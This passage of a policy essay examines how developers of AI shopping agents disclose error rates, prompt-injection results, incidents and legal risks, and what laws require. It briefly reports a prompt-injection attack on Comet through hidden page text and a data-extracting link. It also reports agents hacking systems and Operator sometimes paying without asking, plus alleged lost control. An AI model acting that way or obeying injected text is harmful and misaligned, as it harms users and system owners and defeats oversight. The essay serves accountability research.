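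That omission was reasonable for a 2025 survey of general-purpose agents, but it matters more now that several of them have wallets. Staufer and colleagues have since published the Index in the proceedings of FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The Index's website accepts corrections but still describes the market at the end of 2025, before Muse, dots and ChatGPT Wallet existed.

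### ChatGPT Agent, Comet and HubSpot

Staufer and colleagues examined one agent of each type in more detail.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Chat assistant | Browser agent | Platform for business agents |
| Autonomy | L2 to L4 | L4 to L5 | L1 to L3 during set-up, L5 once running |
| Approval | Required for sensitive steps such as checkout | Works without further approval once the user starts a task | On by default, but agents that start automatically can work without it |
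| Published safety tests | A system card for the agent | None found | A penetration test, without its method or results |

Staufer and colleagues list the risks covered in OpenAI's system card, including jailbreaks, false answers, unfair treatment, cyberattacks and help with weapons. Their list doesn't include ordinary shopping mistakes, although OpenAI had measured errors on consumer tasks for Operator, the agent's predecessor.

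Comet could do more without its user, but Perplexity had published less about Comet's safety. In 2025 security researchers showed that hidden text on a web page could act as a command to Comet, and that a specially made link could extract data from connected services. Perplexity has published research on preventing prompt injection, which may be useful, but users can't learn from it how often attacks on Comet succeed.

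HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, relies more on certificates of compliance with security and privacy standards. These help a business judge how HubSpot protects data, but not whether an agent will order the right goods. The business also can't inspect the OpenAI model behind the agent, and HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use the agent. Even if HubSpot and OpenAI each published accurate information about their own part, the complete agent could remain untested.

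Three examples are too few to establish that developers of more autonomous agents publish less. The pattern also doesn't hold across the whole Index, because the business platforms had more gaps than the browser agents, even though some of those platforms still needed a person to be involved.

### What four developers publish about buying

Of the four large developers compared below, OpenAI has described its controls over purchases in the most detail. Its launch announcement, *Introducing dots*, has a section on safeguards, permissions and approvals called "You're always in control", and OpenAI published a separate explanation of security and privacy the same day. Users can learn from such descriptions which controls exist, but they need test results to know how often the controls work.

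In the table, as in the Index, "none found" means that the search found nothing, though it may have missed information. The older test results come from the developers' own publications.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rules | Every Wallet purchase; Custom Rules for other actions | Confirmation of high-risk actions such as purchases | Confirmation before a purchase | Every purchase through Link |
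| Purchase error rate | None found for dots; Operator made 13 errors in 100 consumer tasks with its safeguards off | None found for products; accounts of trial shops | None found | None found |
| Fraud losses | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Disputes | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Prompt injection results | None found for dots; 23% of 31 test scenarios succeeded against Operator in 2025 | 11.2% of attacks succeeded against its Chrome agent in August 2025, and about 1% with a newer model that November | Research on Gemini models in 2025; none found for its checkout | None found for Muse |
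| Incidents | Hacking by its agents; none found involving purchases | Security incidents involving Claude; mistakes in trial shops | A reported security concern about Gemini Enterprise; none found involving purchases | None found involving purchases |

The Operator figures are old, but they show that a developer can publish its agent's mistakes without revealing how the agent works. The prompt injection figures can't be used to rank the companies because each company chose its own attacks. Developers have also reported such tests in their models' system cards, but a shopping agent adds a browser, a memory and a wallet to the model, which can make an attack easier or harder.

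Most publicly reported incidents concern computer security. Reuters, as cited in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, described cases in which OpenAI's agents hacked an AI start-up and breached an Australian health data portal. Reporters and regulators are likely to notice such breaches, but if agents buy the wrong shoes for a thousand people, those customers may never learn that others had the same problem.

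The launch materials also don't fully address refunds, returns or agents' errors, according to Myle in *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI Agent Payments*. OpenAI's service terms partly fill this gap by making users responsible, but a shopper who read only the launch announcement could easily miss them. Myle also points out that, according to OpenAI's privacy notice, the company may receive payment tokens and limited card information. The promise that the agent never sees the real card number therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI receives no card data.

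How a dot chooses between shops is also unclear. An OpenAI spokesperson said in Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* that a dot may compare price, availability and reviews with the user's budget, but did not disclose how much each counts. OpenAI says it doesn't use information from dots to target advertisements, but it has not ruled out showing them in dots later. Analyst Debra Aho Williamson told Digiday that if it does, it should have to disclose the incentives behind any advertisement shown to an agent. Without that disclosure, the runner might pay $119 at a shop that had bought its place in the results, and the approved basket would not show this.

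A dot's memory raises a similar problem for individual users. Search Engine Journal reported in September that, according to OpenAI's help pages, users could not view or edit a dot's individual memories. If the dot had saved the wrong shoe size, the runner might find out only when the wrong size appeared in a basket. Disconnecting an app stopped the dot from reading new information but did not delete what it had already saved. To delete those memories, the user had to reset the dot, which also deleted its conversations and scheduled tasks.

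### The information that is missing

An error rate can mislead if the developer doesn't say whether it counted errors before or after users reviewed the baskets. Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 baskets and 400 contain a mistake. Users reject 300 of those and approve the other 100, along with all the correct ones. The developer could truthfully report that about 1% of purchases were wrong. But the agent made a mistake in 4% of baskets, and without user approval it would have bought all 400 of them.

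The 4% figure matters more to anyone considering turning off approvals, which OpenAI plans to allow through standing limits. OpenAI should already have some of the data from Wallet, because a user who rejects a basket may have spotted a mistake. It would still need to ask users why they rejected it, since people also change their minds. Figures from Wallet alone would leave out purchases made with cards saved at shops, which Tom's Guide says dots can also make.

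| Missing information | What a useful figure would show | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong purchases | Mistakes before and after approval, per 1,000 baskets | Developers, with reports from users |
| Purchases without permission | How often an agent paid when it should have asked | Developers |
| Fraud losses | Money lost to fake shops and hijacked agents, per $1,000 spent | Issuers and developers |
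| Disputes | Claims made, claims accepted and who paid | Issuers and card networks |
| Wrongly refused orders | The share of genuine orders that fraud systems blocked | Shops and payment processors |
| Prompt injection | How often a standard set of attacks succeeded against the complete product | Independent testers |
| Choice of shop | The shops searched, and any commission or advertising | Developers |
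| Effect of updates | The same results before and after a change of model | Developers |

With a refusal rate, the runner could see whether fraud systems wrongly block one order in 10 or one in 1,000. OpenAI said it would use the limited launch to learn from real purchases, according to The Paypers. OpenAI opened Wallet to Plus subscribers 19 days later, so it probably has at least early figures.

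Totals, such as the number of disputes, would be of little use without the number of purchases. A developer with 1,000 disputes from a million purchases has a dispute rate of 0.1%, while one with 100 disputes from 20,000 purchases has a rate of 0.5%. If both published only the number of disputes, the second would look better even though its rate is five times as high.

Even a good dispute rate would leave out people who keep the wrong goods because returning them is too much trouble. Counting returns would overstate the agent's mistakes, since shoppers also send back shoes they chose themselves. A fairer test would compare the return rate for the agent's purchases with the rate for similar goods that the same customers bought without it.

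### Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic wrote about its agents in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it made public in October 2026. American law requires a company to tell potential shareholders about its main risks. Risks take up 93 of the document's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The equivalent list from the rocket and AI company SpaceX took up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

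Anthropic warns that its agents have deep access to customers' systems and sometimes work largely alone for days, according to Free Press Journal. An agent could delete data or make financial transactions that are hard to reverse. Customers and users might then sue, and the liability caps in Anthropic's contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate".

Anthropic also tells investors that the law has not settled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else. It is also unclear when, or whether, those actions bind the person or organisation that deployed the agent. This matters to shops that take orders from agents, because a shop could ship the goods before a court decides that the customer never agreed to buy them.

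The warning about caps could also be useful to customers. A contract normally presents its cap as settled, so a business that lost $50,000 through an agent might read the contract and give up. If it read the prospectus, it would learn that Anthropic doubts that the cap would always hold. It might then ask a lawyer, though it wouldn't necessarily win.

Critics can reasonably object that these warnings don't oblige Anthropic to do anything, such as prevent an irreversible payment that an agent might make or refund the customer. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list many risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds much of the document repetitive boilerplate and thinks Anthropic plays down its technology's danger to sound like a normal company. A warning can also protect the company,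 which can later tell disappointed investors that they knew about the risk.

But a prospectus has more legal force than a marketing page. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the prospectus misstates something important or leaves out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and its directors and the banks that sold the shares may also be liable.

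A company can also break securities law by describing a known problem as only a possibility. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let a shareholder lawsuit proceed against Alphabet, Google's parent company, over risk disclosures that left out a privacy flaw it had already found in the Google+ social network. By the same reasoning, Anthropic would take a legal risk if it warned that agents might make harmful payments while concealing that they had already done so on a large scale.

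The scale matters because the law covers facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. CBS News reported that investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. If its agents bought 10,000 wrong pairs of shoes at $112 each, the total would be $1.12 million, which few investors would notice. Any damages would go to shareholders, not to the people who received the wrong shoes. Because investors rarely sue over a warning that was too pessimistic, companies have little reason to separate likely problems from remote ones.

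### What the law makes developers publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the most computationally demanding models to publish a report when they release one. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

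SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. The harm must also result from certain causes, such as a weapon, a cyberattack or a serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. These crimes include theft by deception, so fraud by shopping agents could qualify in theory, but honest mistakes would not, however large the losses. For trail shoes at $112 a pair, reaching the property-loss threshold would take almost nine million stolen orders in one incident.

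New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Act is also aimed at large-scale harm. Both laws apply to companies that train frontier models, so a company that builds a shopping agent on someone else's model will often have no duties under either.

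The EU's AI Act covers more companies, but little of the information it requires is about how agents perform. Companies that make general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. They must also give technical information to businesses that build on those models and, on request, to regulators. Makers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to regulators. The Act has a rule on disclosing that a system is AI, but this doesn't help users who already know that and want to find out how reliable the agent is.

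None of these laws requires a developer to publish how often its agents buy the wrong thing. General consumer law might sometimes require disclosure, because European and British rules prohibit businesses from omitting information that consumers need to make an informed decision. If an agent chose the wrong goods in one order out of four, a regulator could argue that the developer should have told customers. The argument would be much weaker at one order in 1,000, and a company that had never measured its error rate would have no figure to disclose.

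A payments regulator could require figures more directly. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator has published bank-by-bank data on authorised push payment fraud since 2023, including the share of losses that victims got back. The data let customers compare banks and gave the worst performers a reason to improve. A similar table for agents would need a common definition of a wrong purchase, but regulators could begin with fraud and disputes, which issuers already record.

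### California's suit against OpenAI

Developers can also face lawsuits over statements they make voluntarily. In *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, California claims that OpenAI misled the public about safety. According to Blycha and colleagues' summary, the state also alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. California has not yet proved either allegation.

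The suit isn't about shopping, but its claim about public statements could affect how developers advertise shopping agents. Under California's consumer law, even a literally true statement can be unlawful if it is likely to deceive a reasonable person, though courts usually excuse vague praise. They might excuse "You're always in control" for that reason, but the statement that users must approve every Wallet purchase is a factual one, and a single payment without approval would contradict it.

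OpenAI's own tests of Operator found that the agent sometimes failed to ask for confirmation. A developer with such results would struggle to defend an unqualified promise that its agent always asks. Publishing the miss rate next to the promise would inform users more accurately and give the developer a better defence.

The suit could also make developers more secretive. The state relies partly on OpenAI's own alleged count of the times it lost control of its agents, and other companies might conclude that it is safer not to count or record such failures. Courts and regulators could reduce that incentive by treating prompt, complete disclosure as a reason for leniency. They could also treat a failure to test for an obvious problem as carelessness, so that companies could not use their ignorance of it as a defence.

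### Reasons for withholding detail

Some secrecy protects users. If a developer announced that its agent could spend up to $50 at an unfamiliar shop without an extra check, thieves would keep their charges below that limit. Publishing the exact text of a successful prompt injection before fixing the weakness would be just as unwise. But a developer can report how often attacks succeeded without explaining the methods. A high rate might attract attackers to the weakest agent, but criminals can already try their attacks on any agent they can subscribe to, while ordinary shoppers have no comparable way to find out which agent is safest.

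Staufer and colleagues faced the same question about their own work, because a list of undocumented safeguards could point attackers towards vulnerable products. They reported only information that was already public and didn't look for new weaknesses, so they judged that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risk. Their reasoning supports publishing general results, but it doesn't settle when a developer should reveal a weakness that only it knows about.

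Trade secrets justify withholding some details more than others. If OpenAI published the exact weight a dot gives to price and reviews, competitors could copy the method and shops could adjust their listings to exploit it. But OpenAI could disclose whether shops pay for a better position without revealing those weights. SB 53 offers a model for this compromise. It lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe what they removed, explain why and keep the full version for five years.

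The cost depends on how precise the figures need to be. To estimate an error rate of about 2% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, a developer would need to check a random sample of about 3,000 purchases:

1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 3,010

At five minutes each, the checks would take about 250 hours a month, which OpenAI or Meta could easily staff. A start-up whose agent made 5,000 purchases a month would have to check more than half of them, and many users would not reply when asked whether they had got what they wanted.

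A disclosure rule could apply only to developers whose agents make more than a certain number of purchases, while smaller developers would report complaints and serious failures. Developers would also have to repeat the sample after major updates, because a figure from last year's model may be a poor guide to the agent a customer uses today.
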